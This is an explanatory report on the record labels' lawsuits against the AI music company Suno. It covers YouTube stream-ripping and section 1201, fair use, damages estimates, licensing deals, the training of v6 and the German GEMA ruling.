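This answers the argument that YouTube is free better than it answers the question Saylor left open about what yt-dlp does. He wrote that the tool might use an issued key to get through the cipher, bypass the cipher altogether, or do something in between. If yt-dlp does exactly what YouTube's own player does, Suno can argue that it used the authorised process without permission, like the company with the borrowed password. The labels can reply that VidAngel also claimed to have "the key", and that the court said only licensed players had it.

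The labels' first task, showing that ordinary listening depends on the cipher, looks easier than the second. YouTube never licensed yt-dlp as a player, so Suno's position resembles VidAngel's. But film studios chose which manufacturers got their decryption keys, while YouTube sends its player to anyone who opens the page. A judge could reasonably decide that YouTube therefore leaves access open in a way that an encrypted disc does not.

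### Suno's answer

Suno answered the new complaint on September 1, 2026. According to Music Business Worldwide, Suno formally admitted in its answer that it had used yt-dlp to get training data from YouTube, which it had already told the labels in May 2025. The labels no longer have to prove where the audio came from or that Suno used this tool. Suno did not admit that it had circumvented anything or that the cipher controls access.

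Suno also said it didn't know enough to comment on what YouTube intended when it designed any particular technology. That intent may not matter much, because Section 1201 defines an access control by how it works "in the ordinary course of its operation". Engineers who can explain the cipher will therefore probably be more useful than evidence of YouTube's intent.

The filing has 13 affirmative defences, up from 11 in August 2024. Two of them, both new, concern standing, which is the right to bring a claim. Suno argues that one or more of the labels lack standing under the US Constitution, which requires a real injury. It also argues that the labels are not "injured" persons under section 1203, which decides who can sue over circumvention. Both defences apply only to the section 1201 claim, so the copying claims would continue even if Suno won on standing.

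Suno has a point that the cipher belongs to YouTube. The labels didn't build it, and they might find it hard to identify any harm from bypassing it, apart from the copying that followed. Suno could add that the labels earn about the same small amount whether a person plays a song once or a program downloads it.

But section 1201 defines circumvention as acting "without the authority of the copyright owner", and the labels say they own or control the recordings. They also license music to YouTube on the understanding that people will stream it there, and did not agree to let anyone turn those streams into permanent files. The owner of a recording should arguably be able to complain when someone bypasses a lock that protects it.

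Recent rulings also favour the labels on standing. In October a California judge found that YouTube creators had plausibly alleged that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, harmed them by scraping their videos, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Reddit sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results, and Loeb & Loeb reports that the judge let its claim about trafficking in circumvention tools go ahead, even though Reddit doesn't own its users' posts. The Suno case differs enough that Saylor could still decide otherwise.

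Suno's other defences are less specific to YouTube. It says any infringement was innocent, which could greatly reduce the damages. This defence may be hard to reconcile with its 2024 statement that its training data presumably included some of the labels' recordings, although Suno could say it honestly believed the copying was legal. It also accuses the labels of extending an unlawful monopoly over music, a defence it has pleaded in the same words since 2024.

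### What other judges have decided

Judges have allowed nearly every recent claim of this kind to proceed. The first ruling of 2026 came in January, in a case that did not involve AI. Virginia DeMarchi, a California magistrate judge, let a YouTuber sue over clips ripped for a reaction video. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) quotes her finding that he had adequately alleged that the rolling cipher controls access to his videos.

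Rulings in the AI cases followed, starting in April. Sony's case against Udio is the closest to Suno's, because the labels made the same allegation about the same tool. Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, found the claim plausible but said less than Saylor later did about how to decide it. He wrote that the complaint didn't explain YouTube's measures well enough for him to classify them, and that Udio could raise its argument again once there was evidence.

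Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channels, and other video creators also sued several technology companies for allegedly scraping YouTube to train video generators. Courts let their claims proceed against Snap (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026), and then against ByteDance (MediaPost, *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping*, 2026) and Apple (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports a similar result in New York.

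| Ruling, 2026 | Company sued | Who sued | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 15 | Udio | Sony labels | Hellerstein, New York |
| May | Udio | Independent musicians | Hellerstein, New York |
| August 18 | Suno | Universal and Sony labels | Saylor, Massachusetts |
| August 19 | Snap | YouTube creators | Birotte, California |
| August 20 | Suno | Tony Justice and others | Saylor, Massachusetts |
| October 2 | ByteDance | YouTube creators | Corley, California |
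| October 9 | Apple | YouTube creators | Seeborg, California |
| By early November | Runway AI | YouTube users | A federal judge in New York |

The eight consecutive rulings are impressive but not fully independent, because two of the judges issued two each and largely repeated their own reasoning the second time. In every case the judge had to decide only whether the allegations were plausible, which is a low standard. None of these judges has decided, after hearing evidence, that the cipher is an access control. In ByteDance's case, the judge found it plausible that the company had circumvented "at least some" of YouTube's protections, which leaves the others open to dispute.

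In a brief against Apple, Ted Entertainment (2026) told the court that judges had "uniformly rejected" Apple's arguments about YouTube's measures since the *VidAngel* decision. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* discusses an earlier California ruling, *Hattler v. Ashton*, on the difference between controlling access and controlling copying. That ruling came in April 2017, four months before the appeals court decided *VidAngel*, so the brief's claim doesn't cover it, and companies accused of scraping YouTube can still cite it.

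Claims about other websites have had mixed results. In December 2025 a New York judge, Sidney Stein, dismissed a claim that OpenAI had circumvented robots.txt, a file that site owners use to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Sookman explains that the judge did not consider robots.txt a technological protection measure. A visitor can ignore that file, but has to decode YouTube's hidden address before the recording will play.

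Google, which owns YouTube, sued SerpApi under section 1201 for scraping its search results. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile, according to Masnick and Dark Helmet in *dmca 1201*. In Reddit's case against SerpApi, however, the judge held that SearchGuard, the system meant to keep bots out of Google's search results, is an access control. If other courts agree, Suno's use of proxies could also matter, since a company might use proxies to get past YouTube's defences against bots. The claim against Suno, as Saylor described it, covers only the cipher.

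An appeals court may eventually decide the question about YouTube. Yout, a website that lets people save YouTube videos, sued the Recording Industry Association of America in 2020 for a declaration that its service was legal. Yout lost in a Connecticut court in 2022 and appealed. Van der Sar (2025), in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*, reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the code-hosting site GitHub backed Yout's argument. Suno and Udio have also filed a brief criticising the Connecticut ruling. The appeals court had not ruled by spring 2026, and no later decision has turned up. Its ruling will bind judges in New York, including Hellerstein, but not Saylor, who sits in a different circuit.

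### Why Deezer is different

Suno's main argument about YouTube is that anyone can listen for free. That argument would be much weaker for Deezer, where full access to the catalogue normally requires an account and often a subscription. A login or paywall is a far more obvious access control than a hidden file address.

Whether the labels' claim would be stronger for Deezer than for YouTube depends on how Suno got the audio. If Suno saved the free samples that Deezer offers to everyone, the case would look much like the one about YouTube. If it decrypted full tracks outside Deezer's player, the case would be close to *VidAngel*, and Suno would probably be in serious trouble. If it logged in with a paid account and recorded the audio, it might not have circumvented any access control, under the reasoning in the borrowed-password case. It would still have broken Deezer's terms, but that claim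 would belong to Deezer and might face the same objection as X's.

The nearest parallel is the independent musicians' case against Udio, in which Hellerstein let the circumvention claim proceed in May 2026 for both YouTube and Spotify. MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026) quotes him as seeing "no reason to deviate" from his reasoning in Sony's case. So he does not seem to have treated the two services differently, at least at this stage.

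No known pending lawsuit includes a circumvention claim about Deezer. The labels' circumvention claim against Suno is about YouTube, and they allege that "many (if not all)" of their recordings in the training data came from there. Jamendo is suing over its own dataset. If some of the labels' recordings did reach Suno through Deezer, the copying claim could still cover them, since a copy can infringe wherever it came from. But the labels would need new allegations, and better evidence than a folder name, to add a section 1201 circumvention claim about Deezer.

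### Does the source of a copy affect fair use?

Judges weigh four factors in a fair-use case: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Whether the user obtained the work lawfully is not one of the four, and two June 2025 rulings about books show that judges can treat that question differently.

Alsup, the judge in X's case against Bright Data, also heard *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He ruled that training a language model on books was a fair use and called the technology "spectacularly" transformative, meaning that it put the books to a very different purpose. But Anthropic had also downloaded books from shadow libraries, which are websites that offer pirated copies. Alsup described pirating works that could have been bought or otherwise obtained lawfully as "inherently, irredeemably infringing" (quoted in Ropes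 & Gray, 2025). He treated building a permanent library as a separate use from training, partly because Anthropic kept every pirated copy, whether or not it used that copy for training.

Judge Alsup sent that part of the case towards trial, and later clarified that Anthropic could still argue fair use there (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Anthropic instead settled for $1.5 billion. According to the National Law Review, another judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, five days after 404 Media reported the Suno leak. The settlement shows how expensive such claims can be, but it sets no legal precedent, and because the case ended there, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning.

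Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same court. Meta had also used shadow libraries, but Chhabria rejected the argument that this defeated its fair-use defence, as Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains. He was more concerned with whether the authors had shown harm to the market for their books, and found that they had not shown enough. The case continues on other issues.

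Suno's conduct falls between buying a book and downloading a pirated one. Much of the music on YouTube is there with the labels' permission, which was not true of the books in the shadow libraries. Suno can argue that it copied from a lawful source, though in a way the source didn't allow. The labels call the method itself piracy. Soon after *Bartz*, The Decoder's *Anthropic won a fair use hearing* raised the question of whether mass scraping is a lawful way to obtain data when it involves bypassing technical barriers.

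The answer may depend partly on how long Suno kept the files. Alsup gave weight to Anthropic keeping its pirated books indefinitely. The leaked code shows that Suno sorted its audio by source and kept totals. This is consistent with a permanent library, but a temporary collection would need the same records. If Suno deleted each recording soon after training on it, the comparison with Anthropic would be much weaker.

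Later cases have not settled the disagreement. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that authors can pursue claims that Nvidia trained on books from shadow libraries, but that ruling was also about whether their allegations were plausible. A fuller answer could come from the authors' and publishers' cases against OpenAI, where outside parties filed briefs on this point in October 2026.

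The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that getting training material from "unsavory sources" matters only for its effect on the market. He disagrees with Judge Alsup, who had treated it as a separate use. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use.

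Sag's approach seems at first to favour Suno, because downloading a free stream does not obviously replace a sale. The labels could reply that it replaces a training licence, and that Suno has since bought such licences from Warner and from BMG, another music company. But Sag also argues that a licence signed to avoid litigation doesn't prove that a wider market exists, and both of Suno's deals settled disputes over its past use of music. Under the Copyright Alliance's approach, the labels would not need to win this argument, but they would need to persuade Saylor that ripping a stream from YouTube is comparable to using a pirate site.

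The dispute over the cipher therefore also matters to the fair-use defence. If Saylor decides that Suno illegally bypassed an access control, the labels can argue that it unlawfully obtained every recording it ripped from YouTube. If he decides that the cipher only controls copying, Suno can argue that by obtaining the files it at most broke a contract that the labels cannot enforce. Saylor set September 30, 2026, as the end of fact-gathering, after which both sides were expected to ask him to decide fair use without a trial.

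## How did the record labels respond?

No public statement about the leak has turned up from Universal, Sony, Warner or their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA). Music Business Worldwide quoted the RIAA in its July report, but the quote came from a complaint the labels drafted in September 2025. No statement has turned up from the independent labels' associations either, although the press follows them less closely and could have missed one.

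404 Media reported that the code confirmed the RIAA's accusation about YouTube, which gave the RIAA an easy chance to criticize Suno. It had done so bluntly in 2024, when Suno and its rival Udio first answered the labels in court. Law360's *Copyright laws nuances pose challenges to AI music suits* quotes its statement that the two companies had "finally admitted their massive unlicensed copying of artists' recordings".

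One explanation for the labels' silence is that they didn't need the leak, because they already had access to Suno's training data. Lawyers also often tell clients to say little during a case.

### What the labels already had

When the labels sued in June 2024, they could only infer what Suno had copied from the songs it produced in their tests. UMG and Sony list 29 outputs that resemble Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". They also point to producer tags, the short signature sounds that some producers put in their recordings. One Suno song opened with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, though the prompt didn't refer to him. The model very likely learned the tag from recordings that contain it, but the tag doesn't show which recordings or how many.

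Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, let the labels check Suno's data directly. They used Audible Magic, a company that sells audio fingerprinting. Fingerprinting software reduces a recording to a compact code based on its sound, such as which frequencies stand out from moment to moment, and looks for a matching code in a database of known recordings. It doesn't need titles or file names, so the labels could find their recordings even if Suno had removed the artists' names. It also usually works after someone has compressed a file or changed its format. The method tends to identify a particular recording of a song, which suits the labels because they are suing over recordings, not the underlying songs.

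A label has to name the recordings it is suing over, and the leaked code was much less useful for this. It gave the size of each dataset, such as 113,879 hours of "youtube_music", but nothing that 404 Media published from it identifies a Universal or Sony recording.

The labels' later filings seem to rely on evidence from the case. In their August 25 complaint, UMG and Sony support the YouTube allegation with Suno's written answers and a September 2025 Billboard report. The labels say that datasets the International Confederation of Music Publishers gave to Billboard showed Suno's scraping. By their account, the scraping had been public for ten months when 404 Media published its article.

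The August complaint does not mention the hacked code, but this is weak evidence of how useful the labels found the leak, because they had drafted much of the complaint a year earlier and had not updated all of it. For example, they still gave Suno's valuation as about $500 million, less than a tenth of the real figure.

The second suit is better evidence of how the labels responded to the leak, since they filed it two months afterward. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, summarizes the suit in one paragraph in *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). The summary describes evidence from discovery and from Suno's 2024 court answer. According to the summary, the labels also cited Deezer's report that AI tracks had passed half of daily uploads, which came out six days after the leak. The summary doesn't mention the hacked code, but one this short could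 easily leave it out.

The leak may also have helped the labels in ways that public filings would not show. Fact discovery ended on September 30, eleven weeks after 404 Media's article, so the labels had enough time to question Suno about Deezer, Pond5 or Bright Data's proxies.

### The attempt to add 61,026 recordings

The labels had listed 560 recordings as examples in the first suit. On May 21, 2026, Universal and Sony asked Judge Saylor to let them add 61,026 more. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reports that they called these "only a small fraction" of the matches their experts had found. Some reports give 61,026 as the new total, but Saylor treated them as additions to the original 560, which would have brought the total to 61,586.

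The labels argued that they were adding works to an existing claim, not introducing a new legal theory, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*. They also said they would need no further evidence from Suno.

Music Business Worldwide's *Suno asks court to block UMG and Sony from expanding copyright lawsuit* reports that Suno opposed the request on June 4, arguing that the labels had "unduly delayed". Its lawyers said this was a familiar tactic in which music companies sue over a few representative works, let discovery run for years, and then greatly expand the list just before discovery closes. Suno said the extra works would require new discovery and delay the fair use ruling it had been awaiting for two years. The labels had already argued in their May request that Suno had caused any delay by refusing to hand over its data.

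In 2024, the labels could hardly have listed recordings that they found only after they got the data. But increasing the number of works more than a hundredfold four months before discovery ended would have slowed the case, whoever was to blame.

Suno's position improved on June 29, when Judge Hellerstein refused a similar request from Sony to add 30,442 recordings to the 333 still in its suit against Udio. Hellerstein accepted that Sony had the right to pursue all its works, but saw "no requirement that it be done in this lawsuit". Suno sent his decision to Saylor three days later.

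On August 18 Saylor also refused to add the other recordings to the case. He wanted to decide fair use first, since that would "likely resolve the predominant issue in this case", and he expected the extra works to cause complexity and delay. Music Business Worldwide quotes him as writing that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense", and he noted that the labels could bring a separate suit over the other recordings, which would probably come to him as well.

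### The second suit

A month later, on September 18, Universal and Sony companies filed a new suit against Suno over 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than they had tried to add to the first suit in May. They have not publicly explained the difference. As in the first suit, they accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's protections and of infringing both recordings made since 1972 and older ones, which come under a separate law. The court assigned the new case to Saylor.

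*Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026), from the French technology site Begeek, mentions the leak as background. The labels had tried to sue over roughly the same number of recordings in May, before the leak, and Saylor told them in August how they could do it. The leak therefore may not have led to their legal action, although the dates could suggest that it did.

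Sony took the same step against Udio as it did against Suno, although the July leak did not involve Udio's code. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again* reports that Sony filed a second suit against Udio on July 20, over 30,117 recordings, three weeks after Hellerstein turned down its request. The suit came only five days after 404 Media's article about Suno, but it followed directly from Hellerstein's ruling. The leak is therefore not needed to explain Sony's move against Suno.

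In the second suit, Universal and Sony also objected to v6, which they could not have included in the May request because Suno launched it nine days before they sued.

### How did Suno train v6?

Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said that the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch", using different data from the earlier models and nothing from Universal or Sony. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* reports that he said v6 was built from licensed music, user data and the team's own research. Suno explained that "user data" meant preferences, not audio that people had uploaded. Its software makes two versions of each song, and Suno collects signals about which one the user prefers.

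Universal and Sony reject the claim that this made v6 a "fresh start" and call the model "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*). They accuse Suno of knowledge distillation, which means training a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned, often by training it on examples the older model generated. Much of what the older model learned from the labels' recordings could then reach the new model without anyone copying the recordings again.

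According to Begeek, the labels based this on Suno's public remark that v6 had also learned from users' interactions with the service. They take those interactions to include songs from the older models. Shulman, Suno's chief executive, had already said on a Billboard podcast that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions, according to Schwarzkopp's summary.

Suno told the press that the accusations were fundamentally wrong on the facts and the law, but in the same statement it said it had trained v6 on its community's creations and preferences as well as on licensed music. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors*, took this as confirmation that Suno had used the older models' output. In his view, Suno does not deny doing what the labels accuse it of, but denies that it was illegal.

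This reading is probably right. "Creations" could refer only to lyrics and prompts, but the most natural meaning is songs, and any song people made with Suno before September came from an older model. The statement also goes further than Suno's explanation at the launch, which covered only preferences. Suno's terms of service let the company use both what people submit and what the software generates to improve its models.

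Brody's phrase "entirely from scratch" doesn't rule this out. Developers generally use it to mean that a new model starts with random internal settings instead of an older model's. Such a model can still train on songs the older one generated, so Brody and the labels could both be describing v6 correctly.

How much v6 inherited from the older models would depend on what Suno used. The audio of millions of generated songs could pass on much of what those models had learned about voices, instruments and arrangements, while records of which of two songs people preferred would pass on far less.

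Even if the labels are right about the training, they may find it harder to win a case against v6 than against the older models. US copyright in a sound recording covers copying the actual sounds, but allows other people to record an imitation. If Suno trained v6 on generated songs, it copied those songs, not the labels' recordings. In the first suit, UMG and Sony say they are not currently claiming that the songs Suno generates infringe. They would therefore have to persuade Saylor that training on those songs is unlawful because of how Suno built the model that generated them.

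The "poisoned tree" comes from criminal procedure, where judges may exclude evidence the police found through an illegal search. Copyright law has no settled equivalent. The labels might do better to argue that v6 is part of what Suno gained from the earlier copying, and ask for a share of its profits or an order restricting its use. But if Saylor finds that the earlier training was fair use, the objection to v6 would lose its basis.

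### Suno's answer

Suno answered the second suit on October 20. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno again admitted using yt-dlp to get audio from YouTube, but denied that this was unlawful. Its main defence is still fair use, on the same grounds as in the first suit.

Suno also says it doesn't know whether the labels own the 60,202 recordings. Defendants often say this, but having to prove ownership of each recording could be costly for the labels. Some of Suno's other defences could reduce the number of recordings in the case, such as its arguments that some of the registrations are invalid and that the labels sued too late.

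Another defence is copyright misuse. A court can refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner is using it to control something the copyright doesn't cover. The best-known American example is a 1990 case about a software company, Lasercomb, whose standard licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. Lasercomb had a valid copyright and a rival had copied its program, but Lasercomb lost because of the licence, even though the rival had not signed it. An owner who misuses a copyright still keeps it, and can enforce it again after ending the misuse and its effects.

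As in the first suit, Suno bases this defence on the labels' alleged monopoly over music. The claim has some basis, since the labels themselves say they control most of the world's commercially valuable recordings, but owning a large catalogue is not misuse, and a copyright owner can normally refuse to license its work. Suno would probably have to show that the labels used their recordings to restrict competition from music they don't own. It could point to the conditions Universal sets for AI companies, if those amount to control over new songs. Suno also pleads "unclean hands", a related defence based on the labels' conduct.

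Saylor is not known to have ruled on fair use in either suit. The schedule reported in July gave both sides until April 9, 2027, to file their main motions, so a decision before then is unlikely. A ruling in the first suit would formally cover only 560 recordings, but it would probably settle much of the second suit too, because Suno trained on the recordings in both suits in the same way.

### How large could the damages be?

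US law sets statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, which roughly means the company knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility.

| Damages per recording | When this applies | First suit (560 recordings) | Second suit (60,202 recordings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 | Normal minimum | $420,000 | $45.2 million |
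| $30,000 | Maximum if not wilful | $16.8 million | $1.81 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum if wilful | $84 million | $9.03 billion |

The headlines used the figure in the bottom row. *Damages in major label lawsuit against Suno could top $9 billion* (Complete Music Update, 2026) had reported a similar figure in May for the recordings the labels were then trying to add to the first suit. At the maximum rate, damages in the second suit alone would be about two-thirds more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June.

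The circumvention claim could add as much as $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If Suno downloaded each of the 60,202 recordings from YouTube once, that would come to at most $150.5 million, which is less than 2% of the maximum for the copying but more than three times the minimum. The labels could recover this money even if Suno won on fair use, provided they won their argument about section 1201.

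It is unclear how to count acts of circumvention, because Suno may have downloaded some recordings several times and got others elsewhere. The leak could affect the count, since it shows more than two million clips in one YouTube dataset. At $2,500 per clip, damages would come to about $5 billion, but the labels could not claim for recordings they don't own.

The $9 billion figure assumes the maximum award for every recording. Suno would owe nothing for the copying if it won on fair use. If it lost, the labels would have to prove that it acted wilfully to qualify for the maximum, and a jury could still choose any amount down to the minimum. The law allows only one award for a compilation, so Suno could argue that several tracks from the same album count as one work. If it proved its infringement was innocent, the minimum could fall to $200 a recording, or about $12 million in all.

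To argue that Suno's infringement was wilful, the labels quote Antonio Rodriguez of the venture capital firm Matrix Partners, an early Suno investor. He described lawsuits from the music labels as "the risk we had to underwrite" and said he probably would not have invested if Suno had started with label deals. His remarks show that an investor expected lawsuits, but not that Suno knew it would lose them. Suno can argue that it honestly believed in its fair-use defence. It can also point to the 2025 rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta, although both came after it had trained the models that the labels first sued over.

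Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors suggests a more realistic figure. It came to about $3,000 a book, or 2% of the maximum. At that rate, 60,202 recordings would cost Suno about $181 million, less than half of what it had just raised. The comparison is rough because that settlement was about pirated copies, not training.

The total could also exceed $9 billion. If the 61,026 recordings were only a small fraction of the matches, as the labels said in May, they could try to sue over many more. The possibility of further suits and the uncertainty about what a jury would do both give Suno a reason to settle.

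### The companies that chose licences

Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, eight months before the leak, and left the first suit. The agreement included a licensing partnership and Suno's purchase of Songkick, a concert-listings service. Suno also promised to launch licensed models in 2026. The financial terms remain secret. Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, presented the settlement as a victory for creative people and said artists could choose whether to let Suno's users make songs with their names, voices or compositions.

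The settlement also restricted downloads for Suno's users. People on the free plan can play and share their songs but can no longer download them, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. Paying users have a monthly download limit and can buy more downloads when they reach it.

BMG signed later, and so did Believe, a French company that distributes music for independent artists and owns the distribution service TuneCore. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Believe had blocked the distribution of music made with Suno. But on September 8, the day before the v6 launch, Believe and Suno announced that music from participating Believe and TuneCore artists would go into the new models.

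Believe changed its mind after the leak, so the revelations did not deter it. It is less clear that they encouraged the change, because Suno had been promising licensed models since the Warner settlement and needed partners for the launch.

Brody said that Suno would share revenue with its partners from launch day, and that the partners would decide how to distribute the money. He declined to give figures. He also said that Warner had chosen which music to provide for training. The revenue share gives the partners a continuing financial interest in Suno's success, whereas Universal and Sony will get money from Suno only if they win in court or settle.

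Artists have less certainty about how they will be paid. Suno says it will develop products built around individual musicians, who can choose to take part and will earn money if they do. The Next Web reported that Suno had no payment structure for them at the launch. The musicians' union AFM has accused major labels in court of licensing its members' recordings to two AI companies without paying or crediting the musicians.

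In the second suit, Universal and Sony also cite the Warner, BMG and Believe deals in the fair-use dispute, as proof that a market for AI training licences exists. Each licence Suno signs to make v6 more acceptable therefore gives them another argument about the older models. Believe's deal may be the most useful to them, since Believe is not known to have sued Suno and so may not have been settling a legal claim. But Suno signed all three deals after the copying in question.

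### Why Universal objects to downloads

Universal is willing to license AI music companies. It settled with Udio in October 2025 and gave it a licence. Warner, Merlin (which handles licensing for independent labels) and the publisher Kobalt have also signed with Udio. But Udio follows what the industry calls a "walled garden" model, in which people can make songs on the platform but cannot download them or release them elsewhere.

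Suno allows paying subscribers to use the songs they generate commercially, and some publish them on streaming services. UMG and Sony say in their complaint that these songs compete with the labels' recordings for plays and for a share of the royalties. The labels also worry that film-makers and advertisers might generate a cheap imitation of a song instead of paying to use the recording. An AI song that never leaves Suno can still take up listeners' time, but it cannot collect royalties from Spotify or be used in an advertisement.

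Suno's chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued in February for "open studios, not walled gardens". Suno has a commercial reason to resist a walled garden, because people who pay for it in order to release music would have little use for songs they couldn't take off the site. The download limits it introduced after the Warner settlement are a compromise. They make it harder to flood streaming services with songs, but paying users can still release some and buy more downloads.

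Downloads may not be the only obstacle to a deal. Suno's talks with the two remaining labels, Universal and Sony, have reportedly stalled, and AI Law Wiki's *UMG Recordings Inc v Suno Inc* attributes this to disagreements over fees and a stake in the company. It adds that by April 2026 the two labels were trying to obtain the details of Warner's agreement through the lawsuit. Those details could help them argue that a licensing market exists, and would also show the price Warner had accepted.

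## How did artists, songwriters and their organisations respond?

Musicians' clearest known response to the leak was a lawsuit that the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three others filed against Suno on August 31, 2026, citing 404 Media's article. By then, artists' groups had been campaigning against Suno for months. The songwriters' biggest win of the summer was a German court ruling on July 31, in a case that began a year and a half before the leak.

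### "Say No to Suno"

On February 23, 2026, seven artists and artists' representatives published an open letter asking the music community to reject Suno. According to The Trichordist's *Say No to Suno* (2026), the signatories included Ron Gubitz of the Music Artist Coalition, Helienne Lindvall of the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance, and Tift Merritt, a singer on the board of the Artist Rights Alliance. Another signatory, David Lowery, sings in the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven and edits The Trichordist.

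They wrote mainly to other artists, telling them that Suno is "not a platform artists should trust". They welcomed AI tools that pay artists and don't flood streaming services with songs, and did not ask musicians to avoid AI altogether. They also mocked Suno's objection to walled gardens, saying that gardeners build walls to keep out animals "seeking a free lunch".

The signatories' main economic argument was that AI songs dilute the royalties of the musicians whose recordings helped train the generator. They cited Suno's 7 million tracks a day and Deezer's figures on streaming fraud.

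The 7 million figure overstates the problem. Deezer was then receiving about 60,000 AI tracks a day from all generators combined, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Artist representatives launch ‘Say No To Suno’ campaign*. That is less than 1% of 7 million, so most Suno songs probably never reach a streaming service. Deezer also removes the fake plays it detects from the royalty pool, although musicians could lose more on services that detect less of the fraud.

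Musicians who license their work for films and advertisements may have more to fear, because someone who needs background music can use a generated track instead of a licensed one, and the musician then loses the whole fee. Complete Music Update's *Suno sued again* (2026) reports that The American Dollar, a production duo, sued Suno in May 2026 and blamed AI music for a fall of about 80% in its licensing income. The duo would still have to show how much of the fall Suno caused, since other companies sell similar software.

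The slogan "Say No to Suno" was still in use that summer. On June 3, the day Suno announced its $5.4 billion valuation, a plane pulled a banner with the slogan over an investment conference in Santa Monica, California. The Trichordist's *As Suno Celebrated a $5.4 Billion Valuation, Artists Took Their Message* describes the protest. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' groups and music companies, also sent a mobile billboard.

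### The Atlantic's databases

Later in June, The Atlantic published four searchable databases of songs from datasets that developers use to train AI music models. Musicians could search their own names to see which of their songs were included. The largest database has 12 million tracks, the next has 9 million, and the other two have about 100,000 each, though some songs may appear in more than one.

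giacomo.mov, in *20 Million Songs Exposed in AI Training Data*, collected musicians' reactions for the blog of a company that sells AI music videos. A breakcore producer who records as Sophiaaaahjkl;8901 found 138 songs, almost a complete catalogue. Vince Valholla, who owns a record label, found more than 100 of its songs and said artists and labels had no way to fight back until the major labels finished their lawsuits. When another user told the musician Quadeca about 295 matches across eight datasets, some of them for videos and lyrics, the reply was "Yayyyyy!"

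SZA and other well-known musicians also objected. The OECD's *SZA and Artists Outraged Over AI Music Generators Using Songs Without Consent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says they found that hundreds of their songs, including unreleased tracks, had been used to train AI generators, "notably by Suno". Sophiaaaahjkl;8901 also described the music as "used by Suno and Udio".

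The databases alone don't prove that. Developers had downloaded the four datasets thousands of times, but little is known about which companies used them. giacomo.mov links Google and Stability AI to at least one of the datasets.

The databases are also separate from the leak, which came from Suno's own systems and became public about a month later. A musician who finds a song with The Atlantic's search tool can't tell from that whether Suno trained on it. Musicians can't look themselves up in the published code either, because it doesn't list songs. To connect a particular song to Suno, they would generally need the kind of access to Suno's data that the labels got through their lawsuit.

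### After July 15

No statement about the leak has turned up from the Music Artist Coalition or the Artist Rights Alliance, although people from both had signed the February letter. MusicRadar's report on the leak gave the artists' view by quoting that letter, which was then almost five months old.

It is not clear whether several other groups commented, including United Musicians and Allied Workers, the Ivors Academy, the Musicians' Union and the Human Artistry Campaign. The same is true of Ed Newton-Rex, the composer who organised the Statement on AI Training that Deezer signed. They may have posted reactions on social media that the music press didn't report.

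### What did the German court decide?

GEMA, which collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers in Germany, sued Suno in Munich on January 21, 2025. Suno had not responded to GEMA's repeated requests to license songs, according to the organisation's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. The case concerned six songs: "Forever Young", "Big in Japan", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Mambo No. 5" and "Atemlos".

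GEMA showed that simple prompts could make Suno produce music that largely matched the melody, harmony and rhythm of these songs. The lyrics were not in dispute. According to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*, Suno replied that copyright didn't protect the pieces, that fair use covered the training, and that its model did not contain the training data.

Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour on July 31, 2026. The court had heard the case on March 9 and had postponed its decision in May from June 12 to July 31, so the leak did not affect the timing and probably had little effect on the result.

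The court found that Suno's model stores the six songs, which makes the model an unlawful copy when it runs on servers in Germany. It also found that Suno made the songs available to the public by returning them to users. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that the court held Suno responsible for this, not the person who typed the prompt. European law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the judges decided that the exception covers temporary copies for analysis, not a model that can reproduce the songs.

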